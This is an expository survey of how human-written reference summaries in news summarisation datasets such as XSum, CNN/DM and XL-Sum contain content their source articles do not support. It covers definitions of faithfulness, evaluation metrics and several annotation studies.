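# Hallucinations in human-written reference summaries and the evaluation of faithfulness

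## What is a reference summary, and when does it contain a hallucination?

In automatic summarisation, a computer program turns a document, called the source, into a short text that keeps its main content. Researchers build and test these programs using summaries that people wrote for the same sources. They treat these reference summaries, or references, as model answers. Many references contain statements that the source does not support, though those statements are often true.

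Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, print a BBC article about a fire. According to the article, a fire crew is still at Plasgran in Manea Road, Wimblington, more than 16 hours after the fire began. About 75 firefighters worked into the night and kept the flames from neighbouring properties, and the roads will probably stay closed until midday. The journalist's one-sentence summary is about an investigation into a fire "which has severely damaged a plastics factory in Cambridgeshire". Neither the word "plastics" nor the name of the county appears in the article. (The text as printed has nothing about an investigation or severe damage either, but Dong and colleagues were studying named things such as places and organisations, and single out only the factory and the county.)

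Both of the journalist's additions were correct. The Wisbech Standard, a local newspaper, described Plasgran as a plastics company and reported that firefighters from across Cambridgeshire fought the blaze. Dong and colleagues could also trace the additions through a database of facts that directly links Plasgran to plastic recycling and Wimblington to Cambridgeshire. Beside the journalist's sentence, they print a summarisation program's summary of the same article, which describes a large fire at a recycling centre in Oxfordshire. The article names neither county, but only Cambridgeshire is correct.

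The fire article comes from XSum, which together with CNN/DM supplies much of the evidence on references. For XSum, *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. Each opens with an introductory sentence, typically written by the article's author. That sentence became the reference, and *To Point or Not to Point* (2021) notes that the rest of the article became the source. CNN/DM began as a reading test. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) turned the bullet points that CNN and the Daily Mail publish beside their articles into fill-in-the-blank questions. *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) restored each article's bullets to their original order and used them as a single multi-sentence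 reference.

### What references are for

Developers train models on them. A summarisation model gives a probability to every possible next word, based on the source D and the words written so far. Training adjusts the model so as to raise the probability of the reference, word by word:

log p(y | D) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, D)

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the words of the reference. For the fire article, one term of the sum is the probability of "Cambridgeshire" after "a plastics factory in". Training pushes that term up like any other, whether or not D supports the word. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) argue more generally in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that the objective does not necessarily reward a model for keeping to the source.

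Reference-based metrics also use references to score generated summaries automatically. The most familiar is ROUGE, a family of scores based on how many words or word sequences a generated summary shares with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words. The program's sentence about the fire has 23 words and the journalist's has 19. They share eight ("a" and "has" twice each, and "fire", "in", "of" and "the"), so the precision is 8/23, the recall is 8/19, and the F1 score, which combines the two, is about 0.38. Replacing "Oxfordshire" with "Cambridgeshire" would raise the F1 score to 0.43. A source-based metric measures how well the source supports the generated text, so it needs no reference.

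Researchers still use reference-based metrics, some of which now measure similarity with a language model instead of counting shared words. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) cites their efficiency, low cost and reproducibility as reasons for using them in a large comparison. It acknowledges that the references in current datasets are poor enough to weaken the scores' agreement with human preferences, and uses references written by a large language model instead.

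Reference summaries are also used as a stand-in for human performance. Maynez and colleagues had annotators judge the XSum references alongside the output of four systems. The models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) outperformed the human references on Reddit posts and came close to them on CNN/DM. Such results tell us about human ability only to the extent that the references are a fair sample of it, and there is reason to doubt that they are. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) compared the best model with new summaries by hired freelance writers, because the researchers considered the existing references too weak for testing whether it had reached human level. Crowd workers rated the freelancers' summaries much higher than the original references in both CNN/DM and XSum.

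### Faithful and factual

A statement in a summary is faithful if the source supports it, and factual if it is true of the world, whether or not the source contains it. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) adopt this distinction from Maynez and colleagues in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. They warn that some researchers use the source as the standard of fact, which makes the two words interchangeable. When the words are kept distinct, there are four possible combinations, shown here with invented sentences about the fire.

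| | Factual | Not factual |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "Firefighters kept the Plasgran fire away from neighbouring properties." | "About 75 firefighters fought the Plasgran fire." (Suppose the article had miscounted and there were 50.) |
| **Not faithful** | "The Plasgran fire was in Cambridgeshire." | "The Plasgran fire was in Oxfordshire." |

A faithful statement can be false only if it repeats an error in the source. The sentence about Cambridgeshire is what Maynez and colleagues call a factual hallucination, because it is true but the source doesn't support it.

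A factual hallucination can even contradict the source. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of machine-written summaries in which annotators marked the hallucinations, gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary of it that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful. Additions like the county are milder, because nothing in the article contradicts them.

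### Intrinsic, extrinsic and entailed

Maynez and colleagues count a summary as hallucinated if it has at least one stretch of words that the source document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count as hallucinations. They sort hallucinations by where the material comes from.

An intrinsic hallucination recombines or misstates material from the source. For example, one article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and that Labour's Sadiq Khan will probably be his main rival. One system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentions Khan, London and the office of mayor, but nothing in it indicates that Khan had held that office. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither states nor implies. The same article doesn't give the year of the election, but the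 journalist's reference and one system's summary both add "2016". That addition is extrinsic even though it is correct, and so is "Cambridgeshire". Another system called the candidate Nigel Goldsmith, which is both extrinsic and false.

References can also contain intrinsic hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President of the United States without connecting the two. A journalist who knows the connection writes "President Obama" in the summary.

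How that example is classified depends on the exact wording of the definition. Ji and colleagues define an intrinsic hallucination more narrowly, as output that contradicts the source, and so does *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), though it cites Maynez and colleagues for the distinction. "President Obama" contradicts nothing in the article, so it is not intrinsic under the narrower definition. A newer usage of "extrinsic" can also mislead anyone who moves between the two literatures. In *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), an extrinsic hallucination is output without grounding in the model's training data. A model that had read in training that Wimblington is in Cambridgeshire would not commit an extrinsic hallucination in that sense by naming the county, and the definition has no clear meaning for a human journalist. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators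 Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) connects such changes in usage to the move from narrow tasks like summarisation to open-ended generation, where there may be no source to compare with.

All of these definitions need a test for whether a source supports a statement, and the usual test is entailment. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second, or at least makes it most likely. In the guidelines for NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), a competition that the US standards institute ran for programs that recognise entailment, the first text entails the second if a typical person reading the first would infer that the second is most likely true. The reader may use background knowledge about the world, but a statement that follows from background knowledge alone is not entailed.

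The NIST guidelines include an example similar to the Wimblington fire. A sentence describes visitors at the receding edge of a glacier in Alaska, and annotators are to accept that it entails "The ice is melting in the Arctic", because Alaska is in the Arctic and a glacier's edge recedes because ice melts. Inferring that a fire in Wimblington was in Cambridgeshire takes the same kind of geographical knowledge. An annotator who applied the NIST rules could reasonably decide that the article entails the county's name in the summary, so the reference contains no hallucination on that point. Dong and colleagues treat the county as unfaithful because it is not in the article and supplying it takes outside knowledge. The label therefore depends partly on how much outside knowledge the annotator may use.

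### An odd word for a journalist

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception that a waking person has without a matching external stimulus. According to Ji and colleagues, the term appealed to people who work on text generation because hallucinated text reads fluently and seems to be based on something real, and its lack of any basis is hard to notice at first glance. They add that computer vision used the word earlier, in a positive sense, for programs that fill in plausible detail in a blurred or damaged picture. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) calls the analogy imperfect and discusses replacing the term with "confabulation", the medical term for producing false memories without intending to deceive.

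Applied to a reference summary, "hallucination" means only that the source does not support the content. It implies nothing about the writer's state of mind or whether the content is true. The BBC journalist, for example, presumably knew which county Wimblington is in, and did not misperceive or misremember anything.

This definition is close to the original meaning of "hallucination" in language research, but not to its current everyday meaning. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), researchers in machine translation first used the term for translations unrelated to the source sentence, and researchers in summarisation used it for content that the document did not support. As language models came into general use, the term spread to any fluent statement that is untrue. In the paper's example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as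 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might consider it correct.

Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation should state its standard of truth, which for summarisation is normally the source alone. Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown by that standard, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. It is unclear whether the reference summary of the fire contains a hallucination under this definition. The article leaves out the county, but that does not make "Cambridgeshire" false, so the claim should count as unknown and the reference should contain no hallucination. However, in their worked example of summarisation,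 Liu and colleagues stipulate that the article is a complete description of the events. If "complete" means that whatever the article omits did not happen, the claim is false and the reference does contain a hallucination.

### When the model answer breaks the rule

People who build summarisers commonly require that the output add nothing to the source. Ji and colleagues describe the tolerance for hallucination in summarisation as very low. Under that rule, the journalist's sentence about the fire is a bad summary, yet the model is trained to reproduce it and its ROUGE score is computed against it. Replacing "Oxfordshire" with "Wimblington" in the program's output would have followed the rule on that point but left the score at 0.38, because the reference contains neither word. Replacing it with "Cambridgeshire", which breaks the rule, would have raised the score to 0.43.

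If a reference summary breaks the rule against unsupported additions that model outputs must follow, either the rule or the reference is wrong for the purpose. If the rule is right, developers are training models on examples of what they want to prevent, and comparing models with "human level" means comparing them with people who were doing a different job. If the journalist's sentence is a good summary, as most newspaper readers would probably say, then a summary may draw on background knowledge and the rule is too strict. Checking a summary would then include finding out whether its additions are true, which can't be done from the source alone. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in most of the XSum references they examined, so the choice affects many summaries, and researchers disagree about which way it should go.

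## Why do human writers state facts that the article lacks?

There are two explanations, which are easy to confuse because a single word can be an example of both. The first is how researchers build datasets. They reuse sentences that journalists wrote for another purpose, and for XSum they also removed those sentences from the articles. The second is how people summarise. Even with the whole article in front of them, people replace details with broader terms, identify officials by their jobs and tell readers where a place is. Maynez and colleagues attribute the true extra information in XSum references to journalists having written them as introductions, and argue separately that writers naturally draw on background knowledge when they summarise.

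It matters which explanation applies, because a reader can infer some of the added facts but not others. Someone who knows English geography can work out from the rest of the article that the Wimblington fire was in Cambridgeshire. But a reader can't use general knowledge to recover a news fact that appeared only in the sentence the researchers removed.

### Opening sentences removed from their articles

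In the code of a BBC web page, the introductory sentence has its own label, "story-body_introduction", which Narayan and colleagues used to separate it from the text below. *What is this Article about?* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2019), a longer paper on the same dataset, points out that readers see this sentence first, often in bold. The journalist can therefore write the rest of the article for people who already know the main facts.

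Both papers open with an example from the dataset. In the reference, a light aircraft makes an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal and kills a man and a child. The remaining text of the article begins by placing "the incident" on Sao Joao beach in Caparica, south-west of Lisbon. "The incident" refers to a sentence that is no longer there, and the word "Portugal" never appears, although most readers can infer the country from "Lisbon".

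An article about the cyclist Katie Archibald lost more of its text. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) prints the article's reference summary beside the remaining text, which begins with Archibald, 22, dominating "the event".

| In the reference | In the remaining text |
|---|---|
| British Olympic champion | A Scottish cyclist who won gold at the Rio Olympics |
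| Katie | Only the surname |
| Her second title in two nights | She won the individual pursuit title 24 hours earlier |
| Omnium (a contest combining several races) | "The event" |
| European Track Championships | Nothing |
| Paris | Nothing |

A reader can infer "British Olympic champion" by knowing little more than that Scotland is in Britain, and a cycling fan could add Archibald's first name. A specialist might even guess the championship from her run of pursuit titles. But the text doesn't identify the championship or connect the race with Paris.

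Guo and colleagues label this reference factually inconsistent because they hold that a summary's content should come from the source. They give no reason to think that Archibald won somewhere else. The sentence about Paris was part of the article on the BBC's page. When people say that an XSum article lacks a fact, they mean the article without its first sentence.

Guo and colleagues also observe that the first line of a BBC article sometimes contains the author's name or the publication date. For this reason, XL-Sum, a later collection of BBC articles in 44 languages, uses the bold paragraph as the summary instead of the first line. Guo and colleagues scored the references in both datasets with three automatic measures of how well an article supports its summary, and found that XL-Sum did little better. This would be expected if the main problem is the separation of introductions from articles,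 which XL-Sum also does, and stray dates and bylines are a minor one.

Cutting off the opening would do less damage to some other kinds of text. A Wikipedia article opens with a summary called the lead section. *WETBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text on Wikipedia, includes the site's rule that significant information, apart from basic facts, should not appear in the lead unless the rest of the article covers it. If editors followed this rule, removing the lead would lose little information. According to Guo and colleagues, BBC introductions were never meant to summarize the text below them, so their writers were free to include facts that the text did not repeat.

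### Highlights beside complete articles

The researchers who built CNN/DM left the articles' openings in place, so a fact could not disappear from the source in the way that "Paris" did. The references are also closer to the articles in wording. Narayan and colleagues found that about 17% of the words in CNN and Daily Mail highlights do not occur in the article, compared with 36% in XSum. (A new word need not bring a new fact. The reference about the beach has "aircraft" where the article has "plane".)

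Narayan and colleagues also tested a program that copies the beginning of the article. The first three sentences of a CNN article score 29 on ROUGE-1 against the highlights, and the first four of a Daily Mail article score 41. In XSum, the first remaining sentence scores 16. They rightly take this as a sign that XSum requires more rewriting. But part of the gap probably arises because the dataset removed the sentence that best sums up the BBC story. The comparison is also loose, since it sets one sentence against three or four.

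Highlights were also meant to get people to read the article. Guo and colleagues argue that highlights and introductions commonly include information missing from the main text, or exaggerate, to attract clicks. They conclude that a model trained on such texts learns "pitch generation" rather than summarisation. Their claim about exaggeration is harder to assess than their claim about missing information, because an automatic measure of support gives a low score both to an exaggeration and to an accurate fact that the article omits.

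Removing text from articles does not seem to explain every unsupported fact. To analyze place names, Dong and colleagues selected the CNN/DM training pairs in which the highlights name at least one location absent from the article. They found 95,387 such pairs, about a third of the roughly 287,000 in the dataset. Their matching software will have missed some places that the article mentions under another name. Still, these articles kept their openings, so at least some of the writers must have added places themselves.

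### What people do when they condense a text

*GUMsley* (2024), a study of which people and things a summary should mention, calls datasets "found" if their summaries come from elsewhere, and contrasts them with summaries that people write under strict guidelines, such as those in *GUMSum* (2023). About 20 people, the researchers and their students, wrote the *GUMSum* summaries, which cover 213 documents from 12 genres. *References Matter* (2025) notes that these summaries were meant to serve as substitutes for the source. The guidelines were designed to keep each summary faithful and factual, and a teaching assistant and the course instructor checked every one. This much supervision was needed partly because of the classroom setting, but the need for it also suggests that unsupervised summarisers do not always stay within the document.

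Psychologists had studied what they do instead long before these datasets existed. Kintsch and van Dijk (1978), in *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, treat a text as a list of propositions, which are simple statements such as "the students complained". They propose three rules for reducing the list to its gist:

- Deletion: drop a proposition if readers don't need it to interpret a later one.
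- Generalisation: replace several propositions with one about the category that immediately includes them.
- Construction: replace several propositions with one larger fact, of which they are the normal conditions, components or consequences.

In *Macrorules for Summarizing Texts*, Brown and Day (1983) illustrate generalisation by replacing a list of cats, dogs, goldfish, gerbils and parrots with "pets". They illustrate construction by replacing an account of John leaving the house, going to the station and buying a ticket with "John went to London".

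Both operations depend on knowledge of the world, since the summariser has to know that people keep parrots as pets and that a journey can involve a ticket. In principle they still preserve truth, because Kintsch and van Dijk require the text to entail the gist. For this purpose, the text includes facts that writers leave unstated because they expect readers to supply them from general knowledge. On this view, "a beach in Portugal" is a legitimate condensation of "a beach south-west of Lisbon", even though it would fail a test that allowed only the article's own statements.

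Construction can easily add facts that the text doesn't support, as the example of John shows. John would leave the house and buy a ticket whether he was going to Leeds or London, so the summary is faithful only if the text names the destination somewhere.

Kintsch and van Dijk go further and allow for content that the text lacks. They assume that a reader's goals create slots for information. If the text leaves a slot empty, the reader tries to fill it by inference. For example, if a research report doesn't give the purpose of the study, their model predicts that readers will infer one. Someone summarising foreign news for a British audience presumably has a slot for the country, which the name "Caparica" leaves empty.

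Kintsch and van Dijk tried their model on a 1,300-word report about whether Los Angeles police ticketed students because of the Black Panther stickers on their cars. They used intuition to list generalisations that a reader might make, such as replacing "1969" with "the sixties" and "Los Angeles" with "California" (a word already in the report, as part of the name of the students' college). A sample summary based on the model describes an experiment done in California to protect students from discrimination. According to the report's opening paragraph, the experiment's purpose was to find out whether the students' complaints were justified. Kintsch and van Dijk mark the protection of students as a reconstruction, meaning something that a writer fills in because it would normally follow.

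Eighty-seven undergraduates then read the report, recalled as much as they could and wrote a summary of 60 to 80 words, immediately or after one or three months. Over 70% of the summary content about the opening paragraph reproduced the text or one of the listed generalisations, and most of the rest was reconstruction. Because the students wrote from memory, some of their reconstructions replaced details they had forgotten, which a journalist with the article open would not need to do. On the other hand, the 70% includes broader terms, such as "California" for "Los Angeles", that a strict annotator might reject as unsupported if they are missing from the source. The result shows that people fill gaps from general knowledge, but it cannot be converted into a rate of hallucination.

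Brown and Day avoided the problem of memory by letting people keep the text while they wrote. They prepared two passages of about 500 words, one on deserts and one on noise, with marked opportunities for each kind of condensation. Even ten-year-olds deleted trivial and repeated material more than 90% of the time. The hardest operation was invention, Brown and Day's term for writing a topic sentence for a paragraph that has none. University students did this in 49% of the suitable places and experts in 84%. There were only two experts, both writing teachers chosen partly for their skill at summarising, so the 84% is only an indication. The trend with age is better supported. The youngest children almost never invented a topic sentence, and 15-year-olds did so about a third of the time.

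People also generalised more when space was short. When 15-year-olds did not drop a list such as "daisies, poppies, marigolds, and lilies", they neatly replaced it with a category word 60% of the time with no length limit and 82% of the time with a 60-word limit. XSum references average 23 words for articles that average 431, so their writers probably generalised even more.

Maynez and colleagues cite both works to support their claim that summaries naturally draw on background knowledge, but the research supports only a fairly modest version of that claim. Brown and Day say that invention requires students to add information, but the students add the implicit point of a paragraph, in a sentence that "did not appear in the text but easily could have". That differs considerably from adding a venue or a date, so the research explains "Portugal" much better than it explains "Paris".

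### Copying, rewording and writing for an audience

Professional summarisers copy a great deal. *Using Hidden Markov Modeling to Decompose Human-Written Summaries* (Jing, 2002) began by comparing 30 news, medical and legal articles with summaries by professionals. The writers shortened, combined, reordered and paraphrased sentences, changed their grammar, and replaced phrases with more general or more specific ones. One writer reduced a long description of a bill that would require websites to get parental consent before collecting children's data to "legislation to protect children's privacy on-line". Another added the name of Gen. Barry R. McCaffrey to "the White House's top drug official". The name might have come from elsewhere in the article or from the writer's own knowledge; it is unclear from the example which.

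Jing then wrote a program that traces each phrase of a summary to its likely position in the article. A human judge checked its output on 50 summaries and found that it had traced about 94% of the sentences correctly. Jing ran it on 300 summaries of telecommunications news written by staff at the Benton Foundation. Of their 1,642 sentences, 42% came from a single sentence in the article and 39% combined two or more. The remaining 19% had no match, so Jing classes them as written from scratch.

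Jing counts a sentence as cut and pasted if more than half of its words belong to borrowed phrases, so the 19% does not measure unsupported content. A sentence can meet this criterion and still contain an added name, like the one about McCaffrey. A writer can also express a fully supported point in entirely new words. One of Jing's test articles describes a program as very easy to use but somewhat complex to install, and the summary says that running it is much easier than installing it. Jing's matching program found no match for the summary's sentence, although the sentence adds no new facts.

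How much a writer adds also depends on the intended reader. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a sports report, which is more engaging if its author uses their understanding of the game to add colour and context. Journalists adjust their summaries in practice. *DiscoSum* (2025) collected different summaries that journalists had written of the same articles for different social media platforms and newsletters. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from science writing. It compared human references with summaries by five recent language models on five datasets. When it checked claims against the source alone, the human references scored below the models' average only on SciNews, whose summaries present scientific papers to general readers. The human scores recovered when the check included outside knowledge. The paper attributes this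 to human writers adding context on purpose. The scores fit that explanation, but they show only that outside sources support the additions, not what the writers intended.

### Tracing the additions through Wikidata

If the added facts come from general knowledge, a general database should contain them. Dong and colleagues looked for them in Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database that, for example, links Wimblington to Cambridgeshire.

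They first used software to pick out named entities, such as people, places and organisations, in each article and its reference. The software matched each name to its Wikidata entry, so that "US" and "United States of America" would count as the same place. They then checked which of the reference's entities also occurred in the article. In XSum, the share missing from the article varied by type of entity, from 59.9% for locations up to 79%.

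They then collected every Wikidata fact one link away from an entity in the article, an average of 790 facts per XSum article, and counted again. This time, a location was covered if it appeared in either the article or those facts. Finally, they repeated the count with paths of two and three links, which can connect entities that have no direct link. For example, Wikidata might not link Barack Obama directly to the state of Hawaii, but it could link him to Honolulu, his birthplace, and link Honolulu to Hawaii as the state's capital.

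| Locations in the references | In the article | With one link | With two links | With three links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 40.1% | 59.8% | 60.2% | 60.3% |
| Selected CNN/DM pairs | 52.3% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% |

The CNN/DM figures are not typical of the whole dataset, because they come from the selection described above, in which every reference has at least one missing location. For XSum, one link raises coverage by almost 20 percentage points. Dong and colleagues state that this recovers 31.6% of the missing locations, while the figures in the table imply about 33%. A second link increases the number of facts to 5,365 but adds less than half a percentage point to coverage.

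Much of what the first link recovers is probably broader place names. A database of this kind typically connects a village to its county and a city to its country, so a wider name is usually one link away from the local name it replaces. But the coverage figures do not distinguish between kinds of link, and a country can also turn up because a politician in the article is a citizen of it. With 790 facts to search, some matches will also be accidental. Almost any article about Britain has "United Kingdom" among its linked facts, whether or not that link explains why the journalist used the name. Repeating the count with facts from an unrelated British article would show how often this happens.

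The remaining locations in XSum references, about 40%, are neither in the article nor within one link of it. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to problems with Wikidata. Many of its links are missing, and a link that was correct when a journalist wrote the article may have changed since. They point out that Wikidata listed Joe Biden as president of the United States, whereas the journalists were writing under earlier presidents.

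However, missing links seem unlikely to explain most of the remainder. If direct links were often absent, longer paths should have connected many of these places, as with Obama and Hawaii, but they recovered almost nothing. The software may also have matched some places to the wrong entries, in which case no path could lead to them. But many of the unrecovered locations may be news. General facts about the people involved don't establish where something happened yesterday, and if only the opening sentence gave the location, XSum has removed it from the source.

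News can also become general knowledge over time. Suppose a volunteer adds the track championships to Wikidata, listing Paris as the venue and Archibald as one of the winners. "Paris" would then be two links away from the article, although on the night of the race a BBC reader could have learned the venue only from the sentence that became the reference.

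## How many news references go beyond their articles, and are the additions true?

The plastics factory, the beach in Portugal and the race in Paris are single cases. To find out how common such additions are, Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set. They paired each article with five one-sentence summaries: the journalist's reference and one from each of four systems. Three annotators read each of the 2,500 pairs. All were fluent in English and had practised on other articles in two pilot rounds. They were told to ignore the summary's quality, mark every stretch of words that the article did not support, and label it intrinsic or extrinsic.

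| Summaries by | Any hallucination | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists (the references) | 76.9% | 73.1% | 7.4% |
| PTGEN, a recurrent network that can copy words from the article | 75.3% | 63.3% | 19.9% |
| TCONVS2S, a convolutional network that also uses the article's topics | 78.5% | 71.5% | 17.7% |
| TRANS2S, a Transformer trained only on XSum | 79.3% | 68.1% | 19.1% |
| BERTS2S, a similar Transformer that starts from the pretrained language model BERT | 73.1% | 64.1% | 16.9% |

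Some summaries contain both kinds of hallucination, so the last two columns add up to more than the first. By this count, journalists went beyond their articles about as often as the machines did. Their summaries had extrinsic hallucinations more often than any system's, although the difference was statistically significant only for PTGEN and BERTS2S. They had intrinsic hallucinations less than half as often as any system's. The references are still the same, although the four systems are long outdated.

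### What the 76.9% counts

In these percentages, a summary counts as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common. Suppose two of them marked only "Cambridgeshire" and the third marked nothing, judging that a reader could infer it. That reference would be among the 23.1% listed as faithful. The faithful group therefore includes both references that nobody marked and references the annotators disagreed about.

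Maynez and colleagues don't report how many references divided the annotators, but their figures allow a guess for the system summaries. Under the strict rule, about 1,530 of the 2,000 system summaries contained a hallucination. The researchers later checked the truth of all 1,869 system summaries "marked with at least one" hallucination. Since this count is higher, a mark from any one annotator was probably enough to include a summary. If so, the looser rule raises the rate from 77% to 93%.

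Annotators' agreement on individual words was "substantial" by the usual convention. The appendix gives Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For sorting words into faithful, intrinsic and extrinsic, kappa was 0.71 for the references and ranged from 0.67 to 0.73 for the systems.

According to the appendix, the annotators together marked 1,807 extrinsic stretches in the 500 references, with an average length of about seven words. Each annotator therefore marked between eight and nine words per reference on average, more than a third of a typical 23-word sentence. A county or a first name would account for only one or two of those words. Some of the excess may come from coarse marking. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, note that the annotators often marked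 an entire machine-written summary when it failed to capture the article's meaning. But the stretches would also be long if the removed sentence contained the news itself, as it did for Archibald's race.

The 7.4% figure for intrinsic hallucinations is more puzzling, because the label suggests a misreading and journalists seem unlikely to misread their own stories. Maynez and colleagues explain it with the example of "President Obama", where the article contains both the name and the office and the journalist adds only the connection between them. If the article had mentioned Obama but not the presidency, the same phrase would contain an extrinsic hallucination, although the journalist would have drawn on the same knowledge.

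So we can learn little from the two categories about what went wrong, or whether anything did. Maynez and colleagues treat an intrinsic hallucination by a system as a sign that it did not understand the document. In a reference, it may only mean that the writer knew more than the article contained. However, the example is invented, and Maynez and colleagues do not describe the 37 or so real references that make up the 7.4%, some of which could be mistakes.

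There is some evidence that most intrinsic hallucinations in XSum references are not contradictions. Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2021) hired annotators to check whether references from XSum, CNN/DM and their own dataset, XL-Sum, contained anything inconsistent with the article. The annotators found no inconsistencies in about 230 XSum cases. If 7.4% of XSum references contradicted their articles, they should have found about 17. The rate of intrinsic hallucination in XSum references would therefore be close to zero under the narrower definition, which requires a contradiction.

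### Other counts

Hasan and colleagues also asked whether the reference contained anything a reader could not infer from the article. Two annotators judged each pair without using outside knowledge, and a "yes" from either counted as a "yes" for the pair.

Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, examined 200 references each from XSum, CNN/DM and Gigaword, a dataset that pairs very short news texts with headlines. Two of them independently assigned each reference to one of six classes. Three classes were for defective references, which were incomplete or irrelevant, named something that the source lacked, or relied on some other fact that the source lacked. The other three were for supported references, which were mostly copied, reworded, or reached by inference. The two readers agreed on 68% to 73% of the references from each dataset, and all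 three authors settled the rest by discussion.

The authors regret allowing only one label per reference, but this should not have lowered their count of defects, because the defect classes took priority. For example, they counted a reference that both reworded the article and added a name as a defect.

Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2023) give two further estimates for XL-Sum in *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*. They trained a language model to recognise entailment and ran it on the training references. They also had three people rate each of 100 test references per language. A reference passed if it would be accurate to put "According to the news article" in front of it.

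| Judged by | What counts | XSum | CNN/DM | XL-Sum (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues, three annotators | All three mark the same word | 76.9% | | |
| Hasan and colleagues, two annotators | Either finds something that cannot be inferred | 71.7% | 24.6% | 37.4% |
| Tejaswin and colleagues, the authors | A name or fact is missing from the source, or the reference is incomplete or irrelevant | 55% | 18% | |
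| Aharoni and colleagues, three raters | Share of ratings that say "not fully attributable" | | | 70% |
| Aharoni and colleagues, entailment model | The model puts the probability of support at 50% or less | | | 40% |

Gigaword's figure was 44.5%, but almost 14% of its references were incomplete or irrelevant. The reference for a report of a rugby match, for example, reads "London testing, please ignore". Tejaswin and colleagues found only two such references in XSum, so nearly all of its 55% comes from references with names or facts that are missing from the article.

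Chance explains some of the spread. A sample of 200 can easily be off by seven percentage points in either direction, and one of 500 by four. The first two XSum figures could therefore be estimates of the same rate, but 55% is too low to be a third. The rule for agreement doesn't explain the differences, since the much easier condition, one "yes" out of two rather than three matching marks, produced the lower figure. The judges' task probably matters more. Someone looking through a sentence for words to mark will notice details that someone answering a single question about the whole sentence may miss. And a judge who is given a class called "inference" can use it for a reference that takes some working out.

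The unit of counting can change a figure far more than any of this. Marfurt and Henderson (2022), in *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products*, adapted existing annotations of 250 machine-written summaries of CNN/DM articles. The 57 hallucinated words made up 0.4% of all the words, but they affected 3.5% of the sentences and 9.2% of the summaries.

Every human estimate in the table above is for whole summaries. This makes XSum look slightly better than it should in comparison with CNN/DM, because CNN/DM references are longer (about 54 words, against 21 or so for XSum) and have more room for an addition. The gap between the two datasets would be wider if additions were counted per word.

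### Copying, and a disagreement about XL-Sum

Most of that gap probably comes from how much the references copy. A phrase taken from the article is nearly always supported, but a writer who rewords may use a name that the article lacks. Hasan and colleagues found that 53% of two-word sequences in CNN/DM references do not occur in the article, compared with 83% in XSum and 81% in English XL-Sum.

Guo and colleagues applied three automatic measures to these datasets, and the results fit this explanation. One measure matches each word of the reference with the most similar word in the article. Another uses a language model, BART, to estimate how probable the reference is given the article. The last breaks the reference into pairs of grammatically linked words and estimates whether the article supports each link. CNN/DM ranks first by a large margin on all three, which Guo and colleagues attribute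 to its low level of abstraction. They warn that this does not make it a better dataset for abstractive summarisation, which means summarising in new words. They add that the BART model had been trained on CNN/DM, which biases that measure on this dataset.

These scores rank the references but don't show what share are unsupported, because there is no agreed score below which a reference counts as unsupported. A low score also doesn't always mean that a reference adds a fact. One of the lowest-scoring CNN/DM references reads, in full, "Bachelorette spoiler alert". It is a useless summary of an article about a television star's wedding plans, but it contains no obvious claim that is missing from the article.

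XL-Sum and XSum copy about equally little, so if copying were the whole explanation, XL-Sum should do about as badly as XSum. The automatic measures of Guo and colleagues and the human ratings of Aharoni and colleagues suggest that it does. But the annotators hired by Hasan and colleagues found unsupported information only about half as often in English XL-Sum as in XSum. One possible reason is that XL-Sum keeps image captions in the article text, and captions are likely to contain full names or locations. This would not explain why other raters objected to 70% of the same dataset. Perhaps "According to the news article" is a harder test than "can be inferred". For example, a reader can infer that Wimblington is in Cambridgeshire, even though it would be odd to say that the article reports it.

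The entailment model's 40% for English falls between the two human figures, but its results in other languages are less reassuring. The model judged 69% of the Japanese references to be supported, the highest share of any of the 45 language versions. Human raters gave Japanese references the lowest score of any, marking the reference as fully attributable in only 7% of ratings. The model judged training references and the raters judged test references, but that can hardly explain so large a difference. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that the model may make errors on this kind of text.

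An older entailment model had similar trouble with XSum. When Maynez and colleagues ran it on their 500 references, it classed 20% as contradicting the article, whereas Hasan and colleagues' human annotators found no contradictions. The model was trained on pairs of single sentences, so it was poorly suited to whole articles.

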